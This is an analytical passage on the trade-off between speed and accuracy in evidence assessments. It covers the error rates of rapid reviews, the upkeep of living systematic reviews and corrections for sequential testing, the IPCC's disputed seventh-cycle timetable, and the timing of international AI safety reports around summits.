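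The median error rate people would accept was 10%, and half of the answers were between 5% and 15%. For a question about drugs to prevent heart disease, which doctors already prescribed widely, the median fell to 6.5%. Across all the questions, people who only wrote guidelines accepted 6%, while people who only made decisions accepted 10%. Individual answers ranged from zero to 50%.

These figures are a rough guide at best. No real review is certain to be right, the respondents were not a random sample, and Wagner and colleagues chose delays long enough to make waiting for the full review impractical. Respondents were also imagining a risk they would never have to answer for, and a minister who has approved the wrong drug might give a lower number.

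Whether the measured losses exceed the 10% limit depends on what counts as an error. With a PubMed-only search, the error rate is close to 10% if an error means a change of at least 20% in the odds ratio or no data at all, and well over 10% if a 5% change is enough. With short searches that combine sources, it stays below 10% if only opposite conclusions count. The survey asked about wrong answers, which are probably closer to opposite conclusions, since a treatment can still be worth using if its effect is a fifth smaller than the review suggested.

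Cochrane's current guidance tries to limit the damage without giving up the speed. Garritty, Hamel and colleagues (2024), in *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance*, set out 24 recommendations and a limit of six months. The main ones on the shortcuts above are:

- **Search:** use at least two databases, and have a second specialist check the search terms where possible. Limit the dates only with a stated justification.
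- **Screening:** have two people screen at least 20% of the abstracts, and let one person continue alone only if the two agree closely.
- **Data and quality:** have one person extract the data and judge the quality of the studies, and a second person verify the important parts. Do not drop the quality appraisal.
- **Reporting:** name every shortcut and explain how it might affect the findings.

Garritty and colleagues acknowledge that the 20% rule comes from experience, and Gartlehner's figures suggest that it saves few studies by itself. If a pair misses 2.5% of studies and a single screener misses 13.4%, a team that double-screens a fifth of the abstracts still misses about 11%. That is between four and five of the 40 studies, compared with about five for a single screener. The rule is more useful as a test of the screeners. Pairs who often disagree have to keep working together, so only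 people who apply the criteria consistently should end up working alone.

An evaluation of 128 rapid reviews found that many authors had not followed the 2020 version of the Cochrane guidance on points such as checking the search terms, often because they lacked time. *Rapid Reviews*, a recent tutorial, recommends the Cochrane guidance but still lists screening by a single reviewer among the typical shortcuts.

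### Does this apply to AI assessments?

These percentages do not apply directly to the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's reports. The percentages all come from reviews with a precise question, a written search method and a final list of included studies, so researchers can remove a step and count what is lost. The AI reports are expert narratives without a fixed search protocol. Their authors choose sources partly from what they already know, and there is no list of what they should have found. Their error rate may be lower or higher than that of a rapid medical review, but no one has measured it in this way.

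The shortcuts that lose the most accuracy are probably also different for AI than for medicine. A five-year limit is the worst search shortcut in Marshall's simulation, but it loses nothing if the question is what the latest AI models can do, because every relevant study is recent. Leaving out work that no journal has published is fairly safe in medicine, but in AI it would exclude much of the evidence, which is in developers' own documents and new preprints. Garritty and colleagues note that in some fields, searching informal sources can matter more than searching the usual databases.

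Reducing outside review is the shortcut that the fast AI publications have relied on most. Both the Key Updates and the UN panel's brief appear to have had much less outside review than a full edition of the AI Safety Report. In a narrative assessment, outside reviewers can also point out studies that the authors missed, much as a second screener would. The medical tests do not estimate how much is lost without outside reviewers, but the gap between 13% and 3% shows how much one additional independent reader can find.

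The Key Updates also covered fewer topics than a full edition, which is one of the safest ways to save time. Haby and colleagues recommend limiting the number of questions and outcomes because they expect this to add no bias, though they found no study that had tested it.

Missing a single study can distort an AI assessment more than a meta-analysis, because an AI assessment rarely has 40 comparable results to average. For example, if a search had missed the small study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, the October 2025 Key Update would have reported only the gains from larger experiments. Overlooking a single counterexample can also leave a review with a false claim about what AI cannot do. Broad conclusions are much safer, because no plausible search would have missed all the evidence that AI improved in 2025.

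Speed also matters more in AI. If claims have a half-life of 5.5 years, like the medical reviews that Shojania's team followed, about 1% of them go out of date with each month of delay, so a 10% error rate produces about as many wrong claims as a ten-month delay. With a half-life of six months, 11% go out of date in a single month. A team assessing the newest AI capabilities could then accept the full 10% error rate that Wagner's respondents allowed, publish one month sooner, and still give readers slightly more correct claims. For slower subjects, such as the effect of AI on jobs, accepting that error rate to save a month would give readers fewer correct claims.

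This comparison treats all errors alike, which favors quick reviews. Readers can allow for a claim's age, but nothing warns them when a claim was wrong from the start because the reviewers missed a study.

Organisers could estimate the share of important studies they miss with fairly little effort, by having two teams independently collect the studies for one section of an assessment. If the teams find a and b studies, with m in common, the total number of important studies is roughly ab/m. For example, if one team finds 30 studies, the other finds 24 and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40, so the first team missed a quarter of them. Marshall and colleagues used a version of this method, called capture-recapture, to check how completely they had matched trials to PubMed. The method assumes that the teams search independently. Two groups of AI researchers who follow the same colleagues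 and read the same newsletters would find too many of the same studies, which would make both groups look more thorough than they were.

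## Can a review be kept permanently up to date?

A rapid review reaches readers sooner than a full one, but it goes out of date just as fast. In *Living Systematic Reviews*, Elliott, Turner and colleagues (2014) proposed the living systematic review, an online summary of research that its authors update as new studies appear, using methods as strict as those of an ordinary systematic review.

Their main reason was that new studies take a long time to reach a review. They present an analysis of 792 study reports on injuries to the brain and nervous system. The median time from a study's publication to its inclusion in a published review was between 2.5 and 6.5 years.

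Cochrane (2019) treats "living" as a way of maintaining a review, so a review can enter living mode and later leave it. While a review is in living mode, its authors commit in advance to how often they will search and when they will add what they find, and they tell readers about new studies they haven't yet included. Authors who update a review outside living mode often make no such commitment, so their readers can't tell whether a year without an update means that nothing new has appeared or that nobody has looked.

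### When is it worth doing?

The 2017 article *Living systematic review*, also from Elliott's group, suggested the method for fields where evidence is emerging fast, current evidence is uncertain and new research may change decisions. Cochrane turned this into three conditions that must all be met: the question is a priority for decision-makers, the existing evidence leaves important uncertainty, and new evidence that could change the conclusions is on its way.

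Many questions about AI would fail at least one of these conditions. Tracking the best score on a benchmark doesn't need a review, because one new result settles the question and an up-to-date table is enough. Developers' inability to monitor how people use a downloaded model is important, but new studies are unlikely to change that conclusion. The question of whether current models help novices make biological weapons probably meets all three conditions, since governments care about the answer, experts disagree and developers keep publishing new tests.

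### How the cycle works

The authors first publish an ordinary full review as a baseline, along with a protocol for the next steps. They then repeat the search on a schedule. Cochrane asks for monthly searches of the main databases. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six pilot teams, most of which searched monthly or every three months. A team studying the Zika virus searched three databases daily.

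Frequent searches can still miss studies. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups that pooled their searches for trials of long COVID treatments. Only about a quarter of the trials had been found independently by all three groups.

Next, at least two people screen the new records. In the pilots, this meant between three and 300 records a month. Any relevant study then has to wait until the authors' rule allows them to repeat the analysis. Cochrane accepts two kinds of rule:

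- **Fixed interval:** the authors publish a new version every few months, whatever they have found. A pilot review on getting children to eat fruit and vegetables used four months.
- **Likely impact:** the authors publish a new version when new evidence is likely to change the conclusions. A pilot team reviewing blood thinners for cancer patients chose this rule and never had to use it during the study.

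The second rule saves work, but someone has to judge whether a study would change the conclusions before the team has fully analysed it. Under this rule, readers also cannot tell a neglected review from one with stable conclusions unless the authors keep posting the date of their last search.

Elliott and colleagues proposed that larger changes to a review get more checking before publication. If a search finds nothing new, the review team only changes the search date. If new studies barely affect the results, an editor checks the update. If the results or conclusions change substantially, the new version goes through fast but full peer review. Each version has its own number and date, so a guideline that cites the third version still points to the right text when the fourth comes out.

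Most updates to living reviews are partial texts that readers have to combine with an earlier version. Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, found this in 138 of 184 updates to 76 living reviews. Only one of the 138 included the standard diagram of how many records the reviewers had found and rejected.

A change between versions can also come from the method. When a living review on psoriasis switched to a newer tool for judging bias, 45% of the trials assessed for one main outcome moved to a different risk category, as did 60% of those assessed for serious side effects, according to Natarajan and colleagues. Without a note on the switch, a reader could mistake its effects for those of new evidence.

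The last step is to set a rule for when to stop updating the review. A 2024 reporting standard, *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, asks authors to state their plan for retiring a review, or to say that they have none. It lists four possible reasons for retiring one: the evidence becomes conclusive, the topic matters less, no new studies are expected, or resources run out.

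### From evidence to recommendation

A living review summarizes the current evidence, and a living guideline adds recommendations based on it. A panel weighs the updated evidence and changes a single recommendation when necessary, without waiting to revise the whole guideline. The panel and the reviewers must agree beforehand on how large a change in the evidence should reopen a recommendation. If the review stops, the panel no longer receives updated evidence from it.

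The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted living guidance for maternal health in 2019 and later used the same approach for COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients, and in April 2022 it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of needing hospital care. Australia's COVID-19 guideline team designed its process around weekly updates.

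The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel do not make recommendations, so a government that wanted living guidance on AI would need its own panel to turn their findings into advice.

### The cost of repeated testing

Frequent updating raises the risk of false positives. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of finding one, and repeating the test whenever data arrive creates more chances to be wrong. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated how fast this risk grows in a trial of two equally good treatments when the results are tested after each equal-sized batch of patients.

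| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The risk of a false positive grows more slowly than it would for unrelated tests, because each test reuses all the earlier data. Five unrelated tests would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. But with enough repeated tests, the risk still approaches certainty. *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis* notes that a review endlessly updated with ordinary tests will eventually produce a false positive if there is no real effect.

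Early positive results also tend to be exaggerated. After the first of five equal batches, the estimate is √5, or about 2.2, times as uncertain as it will be at the end, so an effect has to look at least 2.2 times as large to pass the test then as it would at the end.

The simplest correction is to use the stricter threshold in the last column. Pocock applied it to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, as if the organisers had planned five tests. At the fifth test, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value was about 4%, which would have been significant if this had been the only test. It was above the stricter 1.6% threshold, so Pocock called the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

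Reviewers can't copy this method exactly because they don't know how many updates there will be or how large the new trials will be. The most common alternative is trial sequential analysis. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* explains how it works. Reviewers first estimate how many participants they would need for a reliable answer. They then spread the 5% risk over the updates according to the share of those participants included so far, and require very strong results early on. Elliott and colleagues also suggest a Bayesian approach, in which reviewers start with a cautious expectation, one that a few early studies can't easily shift.

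These corrections make real effects harder to establish. With five planned tests, Pocock's threshold requires a result about 2.4 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The borderline result of 2.2 in the earlier example of forty studies would no longer count as significant.

A Cochrane expert panel advised against such corrections in most cases. Schmid and Chandler give its reasons in *Should Cochrane apply error-adjustment methods when conducting repeated meta-analyses?*. The panel argued that each version should present the best evidence available at the time, whatever earlier versions found or later ones might add. Readers should look at the size of an effect and its uncertainty instead of asking whether it passed a threshold. Trial organisers can stop a trial when a result passes a threshold, but reviewers don't control which trials other people run. Different readers also use the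 same review for different decisions, so no single stopping rule would suit them all.

The panel's argument is convincing for a reader who will see the next version, but weaker when someone makes a hard-to-reverse decision, such as paying for a drug nationwide, as soon as a result becomes statistically significant. Natarajan and colleagues report a compromise in which reviewers correct for repeated testing only if a result triggers a formal decision. The panel's approach also relies on updates to expose early mistakes, and many living reviews are never updated.

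Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve every problem. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* points out that researchers may use the current result of a living review to decide whether to run another trial. The studies available at any moment then depend partly on what earlier ones happened to find.

### How many living reviews stay alive?

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19 in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and only four had been updated more than once. Nine of the 25 were first published in 2022 or 2023, so some had had little time for an update. But only one of the six reviews with a fixed update schedule of four to six months had kept to it.

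Cochrane's record was still better than most. De Silva and colleagues cite a survey of 213 living reviews on all topics, of which 38% had been updated, and another of 64 living reviews on COVID-19, where the share was about half of Cochrane's. Of the ordinary Cochrane reviews published in 2010, 43% had been updated by mid-2017. Cochrane's living reviews reached a slightly higher share in about three years, but that is a small gain for a format defined by continual updating.

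Some teams did keep updating their reviews. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) covers 76 reviews, with a median of two published versions and a maximum of 19 versions. Nineteen of the reviews had an announced schedule and at least one published update. Their teams usually took only slightly longer than planned between versions, but eight of these reviews had then gone more than three times the planned interval without another version. None of the 76 included a notice of retirement, so readers could not tell which ones the authors had abandoned.

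The earlier formula estimates the age of the evidence as the lag plus half the time between editions. For Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19, the median time from search to publication was 152 days, and reviews that were updated typically had 410 days between versions. Their newest evidence was therefore about twelve months old on average, compared with eight months for an annual AI Safety Report, which has a shorter lag.

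De Silva and colleagues compared 16 of the reviews with the list of randomised trials that the Australian guideline team maintained. The reviews had covered 118 relevant trials and lacked another 119, which had over 36,000 participants in total. Sixty-nine of the missing trials came out after the latest version of the review, 49 came out while the review was waiting for publication, and the search had missed one.

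Many of the authors De Silva interviewed believed their conclusions still held. They may have been right, but nobody recalculated the results with the 119 trials. Only one of the 20 reviews still labelled as living let readers see what its authors had found since publication. That review, on the drug Paxlovid, had a public spreadsheet. One author concluded that a living review is usually "just a review that's updated here and there".

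De Silva and colleagues blamed lost funding, fading urgency, the number of poor studies to screen and slow editing. Of 19 versions submitted before October 2021, 18 were published within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later were. They linked the slower editing to a reorganisation of Cochrane's editorial work.

Duplication probably made the staff shortage worse. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* reports that there were 97 living reviews on COVID-19 in November 2022. Four covered the accuracy of rapid antigen tests, and another four covered how well vaccines worked.

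One of the most successful projects used one standing process to cover many questions. The Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas, started its living review of COVID-19 treatments in April 2020 with 18 treatments and 44 studies. Natarajan and colleagues report that after 48 updates it covered 305 treatments and 924 randomised trials. Long-running reviews also exist outside emergencies. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane review with monthly searches and three full updates in two years.

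### Staff and money

Published figures on the resources needed to keep a review up to date are mostly in hours. Millard and colleagues found that in the six pilots, two to four authors maintained each review and together spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on it. For the Cochrane pilots, search specialists added between half an hour and six hours, and managing editors up to three and a half. Even if all the maximums fell in the same month, the total would be about 42 hours, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job.

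These figures probably understate the work needed to keep a review current, because only one of the six pilots published a full new version during the study. Five had some funding for staff. Cochrane noted in 2019 that nobody had compared the costs of continual updating and occasional large updates. Spreading the work out might be cheaper, but the pilots couldn't show this.

By 2026 the living-review method had more rules and more users but still lacked secure funding. Natarajan and colleagues cite a recent survey of 168 living reviews, 92 of them new since the previous count, in which updating was again very uneven. They conclude that the main problem is sustaining the work, since teams lack lasting funds and clear criteria for stopping. Cochrane added the first chapter on living reviews to its methods handbook only in November 2026, according to its home page, *We change lives*.

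### Living resources on AI

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a public database of AI risks described in other documents. Its makers call it a living database. They launched it in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 documents, and by April 2025 it had more than 1,600 from 65. They add material in batches some months apart, so its newest entries can be as old as those in a periodic report. An official also can't tell from a longer list whether any of the risks has become more likely.

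METR updates its time horizons more often, adding results or tasks at least four times between December 2025 and November 2026, but it reports only its own measurements. Neither resource reassesses all the studies on a question when an important new one appears, which is the main purpose of a living review.

Trackers that test one model after another also have a version of the repeated-testing problem. Suppose ten models are no better than human experts at some task, and each has a 5% chance of appearing better in a test. Because the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one model appears better is 40%, twice the figure for ten tests of accumulating data. Trackers therefore need a stricter threshold or a second test before announcing that a model has surpassed experts for the first time.

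A living review of AI would also need rules for both adding new evidence and removing evidence on outdated models. In medicine, a new trial usually adds information about the same drug, so reviewers can pool it with earlier trials. But a study of a new AI model measures something different, and averaging it with studies of older models would hide the improvement readers want to know about. COVID-19 reviewers had a similar problem with antibody treatments, whose effectiveness changed as the virus evolved.

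If a team could update a review every month with a one-month lag, its newest evidence would be six weeks old on average. For claims with a half-life of six months, 84% would still hold at that age, compared with 40% for an annual report with a two-month lag. Updating ten questions would take 320 hours a month, or two full-time staff, if each took 32 hours, the most that any pilot team's authors reported. Two staff is few compared with the more than 30 writers of the 2026 AI Safety Report, but they would have to be paid even in months when no edition is due.

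## What happened when the IPCC tried to speed up?

Climate scientists and governments have argued for more than a decade about whether the IPCC should report more often. The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026). It aims for a cycle of five to seven years, but the gap between assessments has grown from five years to nine.

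In the sixth cycle, the IPCC elected new leaders in October 2015 and held its scoping meeting 19 months later. The Working Group I volume on physical science then took 51 months. The volumes on the impacts of climate change (Working Group II) and on cutting emissions (Working Group III) followed within eight months, and a synthesis report drawing on all three took another 11. The whole process took 89 months, or almost seven and a half years.

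The volumes cannot easily be published together, because the same government officials comment on all of them and approve each summary. Publishing them much more often would also give the authors less new research to assess. The physical science volume relies heavily on climate models, and research centres release new generations of these several years apart.

A long report cycle does little harm when findings change slowly. In 1990, the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. It gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. Other figures, such as how much carbon dioxide countries can still emit without exceeding a temperature limit, go out of date in a year or two.

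### Three special reports in a year

To report sooner, the IPCC usually produces a special report, which covers one topic and comes out between or alongside the main volumes. It approved three between October 2018 and September 2019. The table compares them with the Working Group I volume, using the IPCC's counts of authors and comments.

| Report | Scoping to approval | Evidence cutoff to publication | Authors and review editors | Review comments |
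|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming of 1.5°C (October 2018) | 26 months | 5 months | 91 | 42,001 |
| Land (August 2019) | 30 months | 4 months | 107 | 28,275 |
| Ocean and ice (September 2019) | 33 months | 4 months | 104 | 31,176 |
| Working Group I volume (August 2021) | 51 months | 6 months | 234 | about 78,000 |

A special report took half to two-thirds as long as the main volume. Its publication lag was only one or two months shorter because governments still had to comment on the final draft and approve the summary. As with the Key Updates on AI, most of the gain came from the extra publication date.

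Unlike the Key Updates, the special reports were long, at 600 to 900 pages each. Together they drew over 100,000 comments, more than the three drafts of the Working Group I volume did. Much of this work fell in the same months as the first drafts of the main volumes. Government officials had three extra summaries to approve, and the IPCC's small support teams had to help with both sets of reports.

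The 1.5°C report was probably worth the effort. Governments requested it when they adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015 and received it less than three years later. The main volumes would not have given them a full answer until 2021 or 2022. The report's finding that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 became the basis of many national targets. Even so, the IPCC planned only one special report for the seventh cycle, on cities.

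### Proposals for a different cycle

Some climate scientists proposed bigger changes than publishing more special reports. Kevin Trenberth proposed a continuous climate information service, and Corinne Le Quéré, who helped start a yearly account of the world's carbon emissions, proposed a yearly statement. Governments were more cautious. In 2013, when the IPCC was reviewing its future, they called for more special reports, and in 2015 they decided to continue producing full assessments every five to seven years.

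The Paris Agreement gave governments another reason to reconsider the length of the IPCC's cycle. It created the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of the world's collective progress on climate change, which countries are meant to use to set their next targets. A seven-year cycle and a five-year stocktake coincide only once in 35 years. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) describes three options that the IPCC considered from 2017: a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, and a seven-year cycle with special reports written for the stocktake. The task group on the question deadlocked.

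The table compares these ideas using the earlier formulas for the age of the newest evidence. It assumes a six-month lag throughout and, for the seven-year cycle, a special report halfway through.

| Schedule | Average age of newest evidence |
|---|---|
| Seven-year cycle | 4 years |
| Seven-year cycle with a special report | 2.3 years on its topic, 4 years on others |
| Five-year cycle | 3 years |
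| Ten-year cycle with an update | 3 years on updated topics, 5.5 years on others |
| Yearly statement | 1 year for what it covers |
| Continuous service | 6 months, or less if the lag shrinks |

The two scientists' proposals do best by a wide margin, but they are hard to combine with government approval. A continuous service never has a finished text for delegates to approve. A yearly statement would need an approval session every year, and the session for Working Group I alone lasted eleven days. Governments would have had to give up approval or spend far more time on it.

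In January 2024, at the first planning session of the seventh cycle, governments compared a "light" programme with a "classical" one built around the usual full volumes. They kept all three volumes and the synthesis report. Keating (2026) reports in *Q&A* that they also agreed to publish the synthesis in 2029 but could not settle the dates of the three volumes it is meant to summarise.

### The dispute over the seventh cycle

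Governments were still arguing about those dates in December 2026. They disagree about whether all three volumes must be ready by the end of the second global stocktake, due at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. They failed to settle this at six consecutive sessions, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa. *IPCC Approves Working Group Report Outlines* (Bose, 2025) reports that the Hangzhou session ended after nearly 40 hours of continuous negotiations. In Bangkok, Canada complained that delegates had heard "basically nothing" about the IPCC's scientific work, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

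Poorer countries are on both sides of the dispute over timing. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and emissions after the stocktake. Basu's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that the countries that want everything published in 2028 include many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries.

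The Addis Ababa session opened with three options in a paper from the IPCC's chair. On the second-to-last day, delegates came up with seven options in talks, which they eventually narrowed to the four that Bomzan lists. The last column shows how many volumes would be ready for COP33 under each option.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions | Ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
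| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

The options differ less than almost three years of argument would suggest. All of them put the physical science volume in April or May 2028, and their dates for the last volume span only ten months. That difference matters because COP33 falls in the middle of those ten months.

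### Relevance to the stocktake

The best argument for 2028 is that the stocktake will go ahead with or without new reports. Under option 3, governments would have new physical science but would rely on the 2022 volumes for impacts and ways of cutting emissions. Those volumes stopped accepting new evidence in September and October 2021, so their newest research would be seven years old at COP33. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, notes that countries might have to decide their next steps without consensus on questions such as how far some warming can be reversed.

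Supporters of the 2028 timetable also deny that it is rushed. Climate Analytics (2025) calculated that the whole cycle would last around six and a half years under the dates then proposed, about as long as each of the previous two. At the Bangkok session, the Cook Islands and a dozen other countries said the scientists leading the working groups had allowed enough time for review.

But the 2028 options would help the stocktake less than their supporters had hoped. Its technical phase, in which experts review the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science volume would be published by then. The other two could still inform ministers at COP33, but under option 4 the last one would appear only weeks before the summit. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three by April 2028. India pointed out that, according to the IPCC chair's options paper, publishing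 all three before June no longer looked feasible.

India also objected in Bangkok that even if the seventh assessment were ready in 2027, no volume of the eighth could be finished in time for the third stocktake in 2033. That is a good reason to doubt that speeding up one assessment would fix the mismatch with the stocktakes, but it doesn't show that the 2028 stocktake should proceed without the seventh assessment.

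### Time to take part

Governments that want a later date argue that authors need time to write and officials need time to read. Bose reports that the period from scoping to the evidence cutoff lasted 4.3 years in the fifth cycle and 4.2 in the sixth, but would be just over three in the seventh. This is compatible with Climate Analytics' figure, because the whole cycle can be as long as usual and still include less time for writing.

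Bose's figure for the sixth cycle appears to be an average. The period was 3.7 years for the physical science volume, including four months that the IPCC added because of the pandemic, and well over four years for the volumes on impacts and emissions. The schedule is therefore shortened most for those two volumes, which are also the ones in dispute.

The final reviews show the burden on small governments most clearly. Under option 1, the approval sessions are two months apart, so if each review lasts eight weeks, the reviews follow one another with almost no break. A ministry with a single climate specialist would be commenting on final drafts for nearly six months, with approval sessions in between. Under option 2, the specialist would have two to three months free between reviews. Kenya asked for a timetable without back-to-back reviews, and Chad and Algeria also raised the limited capacity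 of poorer countries. A tight schedule is possible, since the IPCC approved the last two volumes of the sixth cycle only five weeks apart. But India blames difficulties in the approval sessions on the neglect of developing countries' concerns in that cycle.

Hungary replied that extending deadlines does not make the process more inclusive. It has a point, since a later deadline spreads out the work but doesn't give a ministry more staff. Money for extra reviewers might help Chad more than ten extra months would. But nobody has offered that money, and the IPCC is short of funds, so more time may be the only help available to a small delegation.

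Several governments also want to keep the science apart from the negotiations. Saudi Arabia called it improper to compress the cycle to meet outside deadlines, and Russia wanted the IPCC to be free to work at its own pace. Burundi warned that vulnerable countries base their climate adaptation plans on IPCC data, so a loss of rigour could harm them directly. A fixed deadline can push authors to drop a difficult question. But a date just after the stocktake also affects what evidence negotiators will have, so it is no more neutral than a date just before it. Saudi Arabia and Russia are large oil exporters and may have other reasons to prefer a delay, but that is no reason to dismiss the complaint about staff, which comes from many countries with little oil to sell.

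### The December decision

By the autumn of 2026, governments were also arguing about the budget. The number of meetings each year depends on the timetable, so some governments objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one set of dates. The IPCC was already spending more than it received, and in March its secretariat had projected that cash would run out by the end of 2028, before the last two volumes would appear under option 3.

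The Addis Ababa session ended without a budget, and governments met again online in early December. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting reports that they agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". Without any budget, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, thought the IPCC's press release was too positive. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), he said work could continue, "but under very difficult conditions".

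The online format excluded some of the countries on whose behalf others had asked for more time. More than 30 African governments had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than 10 African countries could take part.

Governments put off deciding on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April 2026 that the IPCC could publish all the volumes by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the side that wanted a later date has largely got what it wanted, although governments never adopted its dates.

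### Who controls the calendar?

Governments used to adopt IPCC timetables with little trouble. Climate Analytics describes adoption as a procedural step that governments do not normally negotiate, but IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* describes how timetables became one of the most contested subjects. The stocktake probably explains much of the change. Once a report is meant to inform a particular decision, its date affects the outcome, so governments have a reason to bargain over it.

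Governments control the IPCC's plans and budget as well as its summaries, and they decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can block a date that most others want. Blocking helps those that want a slower schedule more, because every session without a decision makes an early date harder to meet. Winston Chow, who co-chairs Working Group II, said in March that the scientists were waiting for a clear signal about their timeline.

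Governments have no such control over the AI reports. If they had to approve the text, they would probably also gain a say in when the reports appear. Of AI claims with a half-life of six months, fewer than 2% would still hold after a three-year argument like the IPCC's.

### Yearly figures from outside the IPCC

While governments argued, a group of climate scientists began publishing yearly updates of the figures that go out of date fastest. Piers Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2022*, updated key figures from the 2021 physical science volume, following its methods as closely as they could. Many of these scientists had written for the IPCC, but they published in a peer-reviewed journal and didn't need government approval. New editions followed in June 2024 and June 2025.

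| Published | Human-caused warming, ten-year average | Carbon dioxide left for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, August 2021 | 1.07°C (2010–2019) | 500 billion tonnes from 2020 |
| Forster, June 2023 | 1.14°C (2013–2022) | 250 billion tonnes from 2023 |
| Forster, June 2024 | 1.19°C (2014–2023) | 200 billion tonnes from 2024 |
| Forster, June 2025 | 1.22°C (2015–2024) | 130 billion tonnes from 2025 |

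The warming estimate changed slowly, but the estimate of the remaining carbon budget halved within three years, from the IPCC's 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the 250 billion that Forster's team found. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so three years of emissions explain only about 120 billion tonnes of the drop. The rest came from newer data and revised methods, so an official could not have worked out the new budget by subtracting emissions from the IPCC's figure.

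Each edition includes data up to the previous December, so the lag is nearly six months and the newest evidence is about a year old on average. This is close to what Le Quéré proposed, except that it comes from outside the IPCC.

The yearly papers can be this fast partly because they cover little. Most of the figures come from data that other groups already collect, and the methods were largely settled in the 2021 volume. Forster's team does not assess how well countries are adapting or which policies cut emissions most cheaply, the subjects of the two disputed volumes. The figures also carry less weight in negotiations. A delegate who dislikes the 130 billion tonnes figure can object that no government has agreed to it, whereas all of them approved the summary containing the 500 billion figure.

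## Should assessments be timed to summits and decisions?

Every international AI assessment so far, except the two Key Updates, has come out just before or during a diplomatic meeting. According to the UK government's May 2024 press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the interim safety report was meant to inform a summit in Seoul the following week. IPCC governments, by contrast, are still arguing about whether their reports must precede the global stocktake.

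| Assessment | Released | Meeting | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim safety report | 17 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 | 4 |
| First full safety report | 29 January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 12 |
| Second full safety report | 3 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, later in February 2026 | 25 at most |
| UN panel's *Preliminary Report* | 1 July 2026 | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July 2026 | 5 |
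| UN panel's thematic brief | 21 September 2026 | General Assembly's High-Level Week, New York | 0 |

The Seoul dates come from TechRadar's *Another major AI Safety Summit is on the table*, and the Paris dates from a letter to Parliament by Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK's technology secretary. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) places the Indian summit "later this month". The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a design document for the panel, already called for the panel's reports to come out before the Global Dialogue, a new UN meeting open to all member states.

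### The case for a fixed date

A meeting gives authors a firm deadline. In May 2024, the UK government expected the final safety report by the end of the year and in time for the French summit. The report came out four weeks after the end of the year, but still twelve days before the summit. The UN panel also worked quickly for its first Dialogue, delivering "in record time", according to Guterres (UN, 2026).

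The safety report has particular reason to rely on summits, because it has no permanent institution to set its schedule. In *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the UK government promised to run the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term international home. A year later, the secretariat was still at the UK's AI Security Institute.

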